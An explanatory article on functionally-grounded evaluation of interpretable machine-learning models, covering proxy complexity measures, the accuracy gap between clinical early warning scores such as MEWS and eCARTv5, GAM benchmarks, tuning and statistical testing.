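# Functionally-grounded evaluation of interpretability methods: measuring the accuracy-interpretability trade-off

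## Scoring interpretability without human subjects

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores how interpretable a machine-learning model is with a formal, computable measure instead of human subjects. The measure is a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of features (input variables) in use or the size of a decision tree. Researchers use this kind of evaluation to judge interpretability methods, which make a model easier to understand by restricting the choice to simple models, penalizing complexity during training, replacing one component with a more readable one, or adding an explanation afterwards. They usually compare the model's predictive performance with and without the method, and score the result on the proxy.

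Hospitals face a choice of this kind when they pick an early warning score, which flags ward patients who may soon need intensive care. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) needs five items, which *One Score Fits All?* lists as systolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, body temperature and neurological status. A nurse can calculate it by hand. eCARTv5, which Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, feeds 97 features into a large ensemble of decision trees. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) tested both, and four other scores, on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut. Their main measure was the AUROC, roughly the chance that a score ranks a patient who goes on to deteriorate above one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5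 and perfect ranking gives 1. eCARTv5 reached 0.895 and MEWS 0.757.

The difference of 0.138 is a performance gap, meaning the performance of an unconstrained model, trained for performance alone, minus that of the interpretable one. At the moderate-risk threshold, MEWS would have raised an alert in 131,572 stays and caught 13,792 of the 16,693 deteriorations, while eCARTv5 would have raised one in 73,761 stays and caught 13,989. MEWS would therefore have raised alerts in about 58,000 more stays and caught about 200 fewer deteriorations. However, it uses five inputs instead of 97, and staff can calculate it by hand on a bedside chart. Obtaining these figures did not require questioning nurses, and they do not show that nurses understand MEWS better or would notice sooner when it goes wrong.

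The size of the gap also depends on which complex model is used for comparison. The National Early Warning Score, which also needs no computer, reached 0.829 in the same study, higher than one proprietary AI score (0.808) and about the same as a second (0.828). Churpek and Edelson helped to develop eCARTv5 as well as compare it, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence. In their own validation on 1.77 million admissions at 21 hospitals, the gap was similar (0.834 against 0.704).

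### Three levels of evaluation

The term "functionally-grounded" comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations of interpretability by how much they involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task, or part of it, using the system. Ward gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would test directly, in *Interpretability evaluation*, safety guidance from the University of York. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human helps another human with the same task.

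Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out which change to the input would produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Ward notes that once earlier tests have shown that users understand decision trees, a tree's depth can serve as the score, with shallower trees scoring better. Ward adopts an earlier textbook's condition that the shallow tree should not predict much worse than a larger one.

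Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the right level of evaluation depends on what the researcher claims. Someone who says a system helps doctors should test it with doctors, but someone who has found a better way to optimise a given class of models can use a functional measure. They give two examples of experiments that suit a functional measure. A researcher can improve the predictions of a class of models already known to be interpretable, or show that a new method does better than its rivals on some regularizer (a penalty on complexity during training), for instance by producing sparser models, which have fewer features, weights or active units.

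Doshi-Velez and Kim attach a condition to each experiment, in parentheses, that later work has often overlooked. The first experiment counts only if earlier tests have shown that people can understand models of that class. The second counts only if such tests have shown that the regularizer is suitable. Without evidence about readers, we can say that a model with half as many features as its rival is smaller, but not that it is easier to understand.

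Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran both experiments on intensive care data in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. Their algorithm, GroupFasterRisk, learns point-based risk scores from data. In the first experiment, they kept the familiar form of a hospital scorecard and improved its predictions. Their ten-variable score reached an AUROC of 0.844 on patients from hospitals outside the training data, compared with 0.805 for OASIS, an established ten-variable score. In the second, they compared the number of parameters each model used. Random forests, which average the output of many decision trees, predicted best but needed about a million parameters, while the GroupFasterRisk models predicted nearly as well with at most 82.

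Zhu and colleagues cite the popularity of such scorecards across medicine as evidence that they are readable. Long use is some evidence, but it doesn't show whether a scorecard with 40 variables, the largest they tested, is as usable as one with ten. This matters because accuracy rose with the number of variables until it levelled off at around 30.

Most explainability papers do not test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which 128 had conducted a human study. Reviews of narrower sets of papers found higher rates. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers that introduced an explanation method at major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found user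 studies in one in five. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and put the rate at 11%.

These percentages alone do not prove that the condition is unmet, because Doshi-Velez and Kim ask only that *someone* has done the experiment. One good study of short decision trees could support many later papers that only count nodes. But the study must exist and cover the proxy and the kind of task at issue. Moshkovitz and colleagues think that researchers mostly take this for granted. They propose treating the value of a property such as sparsity as a hypothesis to test anew for each task. Human experiments so far give some reason for that caution. In one audit, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence among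 the analysts who used them.

### Why leave people out

Doshi-Velez and Kim give mostly practical reasons for evaluating interpretability without human subjects. Even a simple experiment with people takes time, money and approval from an ethics board, which may be more than a machine-learning researcher can manage. A method may also be too immature to test on users, or the experiment may be unethical. Once a researcher expresses a proxy for interpretability as a formula, finding an interpretable model becomes an optimisation problem. The problem is usually hard because counts of features or rules change in whole steps, so they provide no useful gradient for standard training algorithms.

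Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments, some of which go beyond convenience. Many user studies recruit on crowd-work platforms, where critics object to the pay and the lack of regulation, and other researchers can seldom replicate or even compare the results. More seriously, participants tend to favour simple explanations that match what they already expected. They may therefore prefer a plausible explanation that misdescribes a model's reasoning to one that correctly shows the reasoning to be odd. This argument supports using computed measures to test whether an explanation is correct, but not to test whether anyone understands it.

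Critics concede the costs of human studies and still doubt the substitute. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) ranks functionally-grounded evaluation as the least direct of the three levels, a poor basis for claims about intelligibility or faithfulness, and suited mainly to checks of stability and to preliminary work. Two years later Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, were still describing the same bind: proxies reveal little about an explanation's usefulness, and human evaluation is expensive and difficult to scale or reproduce. (Their way out is to let AI models stand in for the human participants.)

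### What a proxy counts

Even a researcher who accepts proxies has to decide what to count. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes. A prototype is a stored example, and a prototype model classifies a new case by its likeness to a few of them. For example, one model might predict deterioration from ten features, while another compares the patient with three past patients, each with forty recorded values. The second model is smaller if a clinician takes in each past patient as a whole, since there are three items rather than ten, but much larger if the clinician has to go through the values one at a time, since there are 120 of them.

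Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic unit of an explanation in such comparisons a cognitive chunk. A chunk may be a raw feature, a prototype, or a derived feature that means something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a collection of diagnoses. The number of chunks matters, but its effect probably depends on their form, since one prototype holds far more information than one feature. Organisation also matters, because rules and hierarchies can define new chunks from old ones and so limit how much a reader must process at a time. They also list the way chunks combine (a risk that only rises with age may be easier to grasp than one that rises and falls) and the presence of uncertainty. All of these were hypotheses that they wanted tested in inexpensive experiments on simulated tasks.

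What counts as one chunk depends on the reader as well as the model. A clinician already groups autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while a layperson has to remember two separate items. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. A proxy that always scores smaller models as more interpretable would not capture this preference.

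Counting features can also miss a model's structure. In *Predicting COVID-19 prognosis in hospitalized patients based on early status*, Natanov, Avihai and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of boosted trees on 77 features of COVID-19 patients and again on six. The AUROC for predicting death fell only from 0.802 to 0.788. The second model is about thirteen times simpler by feature count, but it is still an ensemble of trees that no doctor could work through at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues instead count coefficients in linear models and splits in tree-based ones. This captures more of the structure but assumes that one coefficient is as easy to read as one split.

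### The models under comparison

A few model types recur in these evaluations. A *sparse linear model* multiplies a few features by fixed weights and adds up the results. LASSO, a common technique, shrinks the weights during training so that many become exactly zero, which removes their features from the model. A *decision tree* is a branching set of questions (is the respiratory rate above 25?) in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A *rule list* is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction.

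A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, each f is a curve that gives one feature's contribution at each of its values, β₀ is a constant, and E[y] is the expected outcome. The function g puts that outcome on a scale where the contributions add up. Because each f is a curve, the model can represent high risk at both very low and very high temperatures, which a single weight cannot do. A reader can still plot and inspect each curve separately.

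*Boosted trees* are a sum of many small decision trees, added one after another, with each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. eCARTv5 is a model of this type. Each tree is readable on its own, but the sum is not, because the trees mix features freely and the effect of one feature depends on many others. The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM) avoids this by restricting each training step to a single feature and cycling through the features, as InterpretML's documentation page of the same name explains. The trees for each feature, such as respiratory rate, then add up to one curve, which makes the model a GAM. The software can also add terms for pairs of features where these improve the predictions.

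A *neural network* multiplies its input by learned weights over many layers, with a non-linear step between layers. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* concludes that people cannot follow the exact path from input to output.

A model's class alone is a weak guide to its interpretability. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that deep decision trees and linear models with hundreds of features are not readable in any useful sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable. A human experiment on trees of depth four therefore validates the interpretability of trees of about that depth, but not of trees of depth twelve.

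### Built-in and added interpretability

Short trees, sparse linear models and EBMs are intrinsically interpretable because users can read their structure directly. Post-hoc methods explain a model after training without changing it. They may rank the features by importance or fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges designers to build interpretable models from the start, though researchers have long disputed whether this reduces accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that nobody yet knows how to design an interpretable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only option.

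"With and without the method" means something different in the two cases. In Nauta and colleagues' notation, an intrinsically interpretable model f is its own explanation method e, so e = f. The explanation is always faithful to the model, but restricting the model to an interpretable form may make its predictions less accurate. The evaluation therefore compares two models' scores on the task, as with MEWS and eCARTv5.

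A post-hoc explanation leaves the original model f and its predictions unchanged, so the performance gap is zero by construction and reporting it as a success would be meaningless. The quantity to measure is fidelity, which is how closely the explanation e reproduces the behaviour of f. For example, a hospital might keep eCARTv5 for its alerts and fit a short decision tree to the scores as a surrogate. If the tree agrees with eCARTv5 on nine patients in ten, the alerts are as accurate as before, but for the tenth patient the staff read an explanation of a decision that eCARTv5 did not make. If the hospital then used the tree itself to issue the alerts, the tree would be an intrinsically interpretable model, and the quantity to measure would again be the performance gap instead of fidelity.

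## Measuring performance with and without the method

The meaning of a performance gap depends on which methods are compared. The gap of 0.138 between MEWS and eCARTv5 is how much performance a hospital gives up by using the simpler score, but it doesn't show what causes the loss, because the two differ in almost everything. The National Early Warning Score is also calculated by hand and trails eCARTv5 by only 0.066, so the need for hand calculation can account for at most 0.066 of the gap. The rest arises because MEWS performs worse than a hand-calculated score has to.

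### What "without" can mean

Many benchmarks compare different classes of model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven widely used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. This design shows how much performance a user would lose by choosing an interpretable model over the best available alternative. It does not isolate the effect of making the model interpretable, because the two classes also differ in their training algorithms and how well their software works.

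A researcher can isolate that effect by training the same model class with and without the constraint. In *IGANN Sparse*, Stoecker, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) added a step that selects features at the start of training to IGANN, a GAM whose curves come from small neural networks. They trained IGANN with and without this step on 14 datasets. On a crime dataset with 100 features, the sparse version kept 4% of them, and its prediction error rose from 0.771 to 0.778. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the rise comes from dropping features. But full IGANN is already a GAM, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by using an additive model.

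*NODE-GAM* (2021) compares a neural GAM, the same GAM with pairwise terms, and NODE, the unrestricted network that both build on. On two of six large datasets, NODE did much better than every additive model, with or without pairwise terms. This is probably because those datasets contain interactions among three or more features, which a model limited to pairs cannot represent.

With neural networks, researchers can also replace one component of a trained network with a more readable one, measure performance, and swap the original back. Everything else in the network stays fixed, so the difference is the effect of that replacement on that network. However, the other components learned to work with the original. A network trained with the readable component from the start might lose less. (Deleting a feature from a trained model without retraining it raises the same problem.)

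### Running the comparison

To measure the performance gap between a GAM and boosted trees on hospital records, a researcher should train both models on one set of patients and test both on another, so that an easy test set helps both equally. Taking one of the two scores from an earlier paper is risky even if the dataset has the same name. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and often found several versions under one name, with different features or even different prediction targets.

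The next step is tuning, the choice of settings such as tree depth or learning rate that training does not determine. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the one with the best score on validation data, which they hold back from training. That score is partly luck. If 200 settings are equally good and each measurement has a random error of about 0.01, the best of them will look about 0.027 better than it is. A plain linear regression has no settings to tune, so its score is not inflated in this way. Reporting validation scores therefore tends to overstate the more complex model's performance and widen the gap.

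Nested cross-validation removes this bias with two loops. The outer loop sets part of the data aside as a test set. The inner loop splits the remaining data into parts, trains a model with each candidate setting on some of them, scores it on the others and picks the best setting. The researcher scores that choice once on the test set, then repeats the procedure with a different part set aside. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, call nested resampling necessary whenever a study involves tuning. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) credits Cawley and Talbot with showing the need for it. Erickson and colleagues used eight inner parts, with 30 outer test sets for datasets of under 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones.

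The full procedure takes a lot of computation, so large studies often simplify it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They used four outer test sets and, for each, chose settings on a single validation set instead of an inner loop. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) describes an even simpler design, with one fixed split into training, validation and test data, and 15 training runs of the best setting found. Both designs keep the test data out of tuning, which matters most. But the choice of settings is noisier, which can leave a model performing somewhat below its best.

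Researchers also need to tune both models with equal care. The usual rule is to give each model the same number of trials, such as the 200 random settings that Erickson and colleagues allowed each tunable model. Equal trials do not help a model if the researcher searches the wrong range, so Erickson and colleagues took the range for EBM from its developers. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) used the same kind of automatic search for EBM and XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees, and always started EBM's search with its developers' recommended values. These details can decide the result. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, repeats Rudin's point that differences between algorithms are often small next to the effects of tuning. It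 also found that papers described their datasets and models very inconsistently.

Some differences between the two arms are deliberate. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. That limit is part of the interpretability method, so an unconstrained model should not have it. Erickson and colleagues found that most models performed best when they averaged the predictions of several tuned versions. Boosted trees in the "without" arm can be averaged this way, but averaging ten short decision trees would leave the reader with ten trees to follow instead of one.

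A second test should use data that differ from the training data, as Zhu and colleagues did with patients from other hospitals. Billa and colleagues created such differences artificially. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases in the test set by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, they removed a quarter of the range from training and tested on it, much like training on cheaper houses and predicting the prices of the most expensive ones. They did not retune the models. Decision trees ranked lower for regression under this test, probably in part because a tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so it cannot predict a price higher than any it was trained on. TabArena does not test distribution shift, so its rankings apply only to new data that resemble the training data.

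### Units

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. In Edelson and colleagues' data, fewer than 5% of stays involved a deterioration, so a model that never raised an alert would have been about 95% accurate. AUROC, often shortened to AUC, avoids this by measuring how well a model ranks cases, but it ignores whether the predicted probabilities are right. For numerical outcomes, researchers often use R²:

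R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average outcome)

A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

None of these units averages well across datasets, because a gap of 0.01 may be trivial on one and large on another. Many benchmarks therefore rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks, which discards the size of the differences. The following AUROC figures are invented:

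| Dataset | Boosted trees | GAM | Short tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.701 |
| 4 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.651 |
| Average AUROC | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.777 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The GAM has the worst average rank, although it never scores more than 0.001 below the boosted trees. The short tree ranks above it despite scoring 0.1 below the boosted trees on half of the datasets. If only the short tree and the boosted trees were compared, each would rank first on two datasets, and their average ranks would be equal.

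Elo ratings have the same weakness. They turn wins and losses on individual datasets into a score, and the difference between two scores gives the expected share of wins. In TabArena, a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time, whether the margin is 0.001 or 0.1. A reader who wants to know how much performance is lost for interpretability therefore needs the gap on each dataset in its original unit as well as the ranking.

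### Significance tests

The *Friedman test* asks whether the ranks differ by more than chance would produce if all the models were equally good. With m models and n datasets, and with Rⱼ as the sum of model j's ranks, the statistic is

S = 12 / (n m (m + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − n(m + 1)/2)²

In the table above, the rank sums are 6, 10 and 8, where chance would give 8 on average. This makes S equal to 2, but significance at the usual 5% level requires about 6, so four datasets are too few to separate these models by rank.

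If the Friedman test finds a difference, researchers often use the *Nemenyi test* to identify which models differ. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference, z√(m(m + 1)/6n), where z depends on the significance level and the number of comparisons. But a model's average rank depends on which other models are in the study. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, compared two simple classifiers on 54 datasets in ten pools, each with two other classifiers. The test found a significant difference between the two in seven pools and none in three, although their accuracies never changed. They also describe how a researcher could use this to inflate a new model's lead, even by accident. If a study includes several weaker variants of the new model, they can rank between it and its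 rival whenever the new model wins, which widens the gap between the two models' average ranks.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* instead. It takes the difference between two models on each dataset, ranks these differences by absolute size, and compares the sum of the ranks for positive differences with the sum for negative ones. Other models don't affect the result, and larger differences count for more. Billa and colleagues used both approaches on their regression datasets. EBM alone ranked first, but the Wilcoxon test found no significant difference between it and symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula.

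A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two almost equally good classifiers and found that the Wilcoxon test gave a significant result about a quarter of the time with 50 datasets, and more often with more datasets. Molnar and colleagues advise choosing a complex model only if its advantage is both significant and relevant, and they leave it to the practitioner to judge relevance.

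### Showing that nothing is lost

Researchers working on interpretable models more often need to show that there is *no* meaningful gap. A non-significant result is weak evidence for that, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that a meaningful gap exists. Before the experiment, the researcher sets a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, and then tries to rule out anything larger.

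The standard version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.01 AUROC, the first test's null hypothesis is that the interpretable model is worse by 0.01 or more, and the second's is that it is better by 0.01 or more. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.01 and 0.01. An interval from −0.003 to 0.015 does not meet this condition. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes losses larger than the margin. An interval from 0.001 to 0.007 does meet it, and shows a real loss that is too small to matter. A researcher who only wants to rule out a loss of 0.01 or more needs just the first test.

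Showing that two methods perform equivalently takes more data than most studies collect. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) revisit an experiment in which two ways of training an image model, each run twice, came within 0.006 AUROC of each other. Given how much the runs varied, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

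Their variance formula explains why a larger test set cannot replace the extra runs. If each method has n runs and both are equally noisy, the variance of the measured gap is

2(σ² + v) / n

Here σ² is the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, and v is the noise from having a limited number of test cases. A larger test set reduces v but leaves σ² as it is. (The formula assumes that each run gets its own test sample. When all runs share one, as they usually do, more runs make the gap more certain for that sample but not for others.)

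Choosing the margin is harder than running the test. One proposal treats differences in accuracy below 1% as irrelevant, but *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) warns against using that figure for other measures. A margin that depends on noise allows larger losses in noisier experiments. Stoecker and colleagues used such a margin to compare IGANN Sparse with full IGANN. They counted the sparse model as better if its score was within one standard deviation of the full model's, reasoning that it is easier to understand. By this rule, it was significantly better on 11 of the 14 datasets, although its average score was slightly lower on all 14. On a dataset of departing customers, it counted as better despite scoring 0.011 AUROC lower, because the standard deviation was 0.012. On an airline dataset, it counted as worse after scoring only 0.004 lower, because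 the standard deviation was 0.002.

### The IGANN and EBM dispute

Studies may disagree about which GAM predicts best because of the search range used for a single setting. *Interpretable generalized additive neural networks* (Kraus, Tschernutter and colleagues, 2023) introduced IGANN. According to Billa and colleagues, IGANN could outperform EBM in that study, especially on datasets with few rows or few features. In Billa and colleagues' own benchmark, EBM often predicts better. They attribute the earlier result to the narrow search range that Kraus and colleagues gave EBM, with the number of interactions set to zero.

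That setting disables EBM's pairwise terms, which *InterpretML* (2019) counts among its main improvements over traditional GAMs. If the risk from low blood pressure depends on age, an EBM without these terms can't model that dependence. The earlier comparison was therefore an unfair test of EBM at its best.

Comparing IGANN and EBM with interactions off may have been a fair test of which algorithm fits curves better, since both models then add up one curve per feature. PyPI's *IGANN*, the software's download page, lists no setting for interactions, and Stoecker and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original IGANN, mention pairwise terms as future work. Billa and colleagues let EBM use up to two pairwise terms, so their comparison shows which package predicts better as a whole, and both results could be correct.

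Missing interactions may not explain all of the disagreement. IGANN did best on small datasets, which offer little data for learning interactions. Billa and colleagues also gave EBM a fairly narrow range of settings, with at most 200 rounds of boosting. Running EBM on the same splits with interactions off and then on would show how much of the disagreement comes from that setting.

### Training time

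Accuracy also doesn't measure how long it takes to find an interpretable model. An ordinary decision tree is quick to train because the algorithm picks the best question at each branch and never revises earlier choices. GOSDT, short for Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, searches for the tree with the best overall balance of accuracy and size. In Billa and colleagues' benchmark, its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

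Whether the longer training time matters depends on how often someone has to train the model. A hospital that updates its score once a year can easily wait 100 seconds instead of one. But trying 50 settings on each of four splits requires 200 training runs, which would take about three minutes at one second each and five and a half hours at 100 seconds each.

Slow training can also lower a method's measured accuracy. Billa and colleagues stopped tuning after 6,000 seconds, so a slow method might try fewer settings than a fast one. To check for this kind of effect in symbolic regression, they tripled its training time on ten large datasets, and its accuracy hardly changed. Some methods do not finish at all. In *NODE-GAM*, EBM could not run on a dataset with 2,000 features, and an older kind of GAM ran out of memory on five of the six large datasets. Averaging over only the datasets a method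 completes would hide these failures.

Training times also depend on hardware. IGANN was the slowest method that Billa and colleagues timed, although its download page advertises very fast training. They ran every method on a single processor core without a graphics card, and they expect IGANN would train much faster with one.

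## Measuring interpretability by size and structure

The other half of the evaluation is the proxy score, and researchers have many proxies to choose from. Most measure some kind of size, but a model can be small in one respect and large in another.

### Counts within one model class

The simplest proxies count a trained model's parts. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ones: nonzero coefficients for linear models, splits for decision trees and depth for rule lists.

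Counting nonzero coefficients often requires a cutoff, because training can leave weights that are tiny but not exactly zero. Billa and colleagues treat anything below 10⁻⁶ as zero. A cutoff like this only makes sense if the features have similar scales, because a weight per gram is a thousand times smaller than the equivalent weight per kilogram. The count also treats all terms alike, so in polynomial regression, which adds squares and products of features, a coefficient on age × blood pressure counts the same as one on age alone.

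A tree's size can be measured by its depth or by its number of splits or leaves. A tree with s yes-or-no splits has s + 1 leaves, so counting splits and counting leaves rank trees identically, but depth can rank them differently. For example, a chain of ten splits, each leading to at least one leaf, has depth 10 and 11 leaves, while a full tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves. The chain is larger by depth but smaller by number of leaves. Depth suits a reader who wants to follow one prediction, while the number of leaves suits one who wants to check the whole model.

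A short model can also be confusing. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of predicting a child's age from height and weight, where the best linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight (both on standardised scales). It has only two coefficients, but one of them is odd. Heavier children tend to be older, so the negative weight makes sense only once height is in the model. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore score the explanation of a model, which they define as a sequence of models that starts from zero and changes one coefficient at a time. The shortest sequence has exactly as many steps as the model has nonzero coefficients, so the usual count is a special case. Their broader score also penalizes errors along the way:

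L = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷc_K

Here c₁ to c_K are the prediction errors after each of the K steps, γ is a positive number that the user chooses, and lower scores are better. Introducing height first gives errors of 1.13 and then 0.25. Introducing weight first gives 4.74 and then 0.25, and 4.74 is worse than the error of 2.04 with no features. A third sequence starts with a smaller coefficient for height, adds weight, and then corrects height, with errors of 0.60, 0.43 and 0.25. If γ is 1, this three-step explanation scores 1.28, which is better than the 1.38 for the two-step explanation that starts with height. If γ is 2, the two-step explanation is better, with a score of 3.26 compared with 4.92. The data don't determine γ, so the user has to decide how much sensible intermediate steps matter.

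### Measures for any prediction function

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, define three measures that need only a model's predictions, so they work for any model class. They start by splitting the prediction function into parts:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p) + interactions

The constant f₀ is the average prediction, and each f_j is a main effect, a curve for one feature. Estimating a main effect means moving the feature across one small interval at a time, averaging the change in the prediction over the cases in that interval, and adding up the changes. The interactions are what remains of the prediction after subtracting the constant and the curves.

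The first measure is the *number of features* (NF) the model uses. For each feature, the algorithm draws a sample of cases, replaces the feature's value in each with a different value from the data, and counts the feature as used if any prediction changes. This can miss a feature the model uses, but it never counts one the model ignores. For decision trees that predict house prices, the estimate was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 sampled cases, by 0.02 with 50, and not at all with 500. For linear models it was always right, because any change to a feature with a nonzero weight changes the prediction, while a tree's prediction changes only if the new value crosses a threshold.

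NF counts a feature in full however little it matters. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) propose effective complexity, a count for explanations of single predictions that can leave out features that matter little. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must hold fixed to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance while the others vary.

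The second measure is *interaction strength* (IAS):

IAS = Σ (f(x) − f_main(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f₀)²

Here f_main is the constant plus the main effects, and the sums run over the data. IAS is the share of the variation in the predictions that the separate curves do not reproduce. It is zero for a GAM without pairwise terms.

The third is *main effect complexity* (MEC), which measures how wiggly the curves are. The algorithm approximates each curve with as few straight segments as it can while still capturing 95% of the curve's variance. With K segments, the score for feature j is

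MEC_j = K + (number of segments with a nonzero slope) − 1

A straight line scores 1 and a V shape scores 3. The model's MEC is the average of these scores over all features, giving more weight to features with more influence on the prediction.

Molnar and colleagues applied the measures to models that predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from eight features. Four of the models scored as follows:

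| Model | Squared error | MEC | IAS | NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Linear model | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 8 |
| Support vector machine | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 8 |

The support vector machine, which predicts from a new case's similarity to stored training cases, is as accurate as the random forest. Its separate curves account for 88% of the variation in its predictions, compared with 70% for the forest, so plots of the curves describe it more reliably. Neither model's internal structure is readable, and the two would score the same if judged only by how many features they use.

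The tree has the worst MEC in the table, although it is the easiest of the four to draw. A tree of depth two that splits on a single feature has up to four flat levels, so its MEC can reach 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. Its IAS should be exactly zero because one feature has nothing to interact with, so the 0.02 is presumably estimation error. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees. IAS also combines all interactions into one number, so it doesn't distinguish an interaction between two features, which a reader could plot, from one among five, which a reader could not.

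Schneider, Bischl and Thomas adapted this approach in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*. For a dataset with p features, they use three relative counts:

NF = (features that can change the prediction) / p

NI = (pairs of features that interact) / (p(p − 1)/2)

NNM = (features with a non-monotone effect) / p

Two features do not interact if the prediction function is the sum of one function that leaves out the first feature and another that leaves out the second. A feature's effect is non-monotone if raising its value increases the prediction in some cases and decreases it in others. Unlike IAS, NI counts interactions regardless of their strength. It also counts pairs that are linked only indirectly, which penalizes interactions among three or more features. For example, if age interacts with blood pressure, and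 blood pressure with heart rate, then age and heart rate also count as a pair. With ten features, that raises NI from 2/45 to 3/45.

Where possible, Schneider and colleagues read NF and NI directly from the model, for example by checking every split in every boosted tree. Testing for monotonicity is less reliable, so they infer NNM from the training settings and count a feature as monotone only if the model class or a training constraint guarantees it. These conventions put EBMs at a disadvantage. EBM training cycles through all features, so NF is always 1, the worst possible score. They also set NNM to 1 for EBMs, even if every curve happens to be monotone, because the EBM software they used could not enforce monotonicity.

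Dividing by p makes the three counts comparable, which is useful when an algorithm minimises them together, but it makes each count hard to compare across datasets. A model that uses ten features scores 0.5 on a dataset of 20 features and 0.01 on one of 1,000, though the reader has ten features to understand in both cases. Schneider and colleagues warn that a model that scores low on all three counts can still be complex.

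### Operations and bits

Most of these measures describe the whole model, but someone checking a single prediction may care more about how much work that takes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the operations a model performs on a given input as a proxy for the work a person would do by hand or with a calculator. To get the count, they rewrote the prediction code of a standard software library in plain Python and logged each arithmetic and true-or-false operation as it ran. They then checked the count against the performance of human participants.

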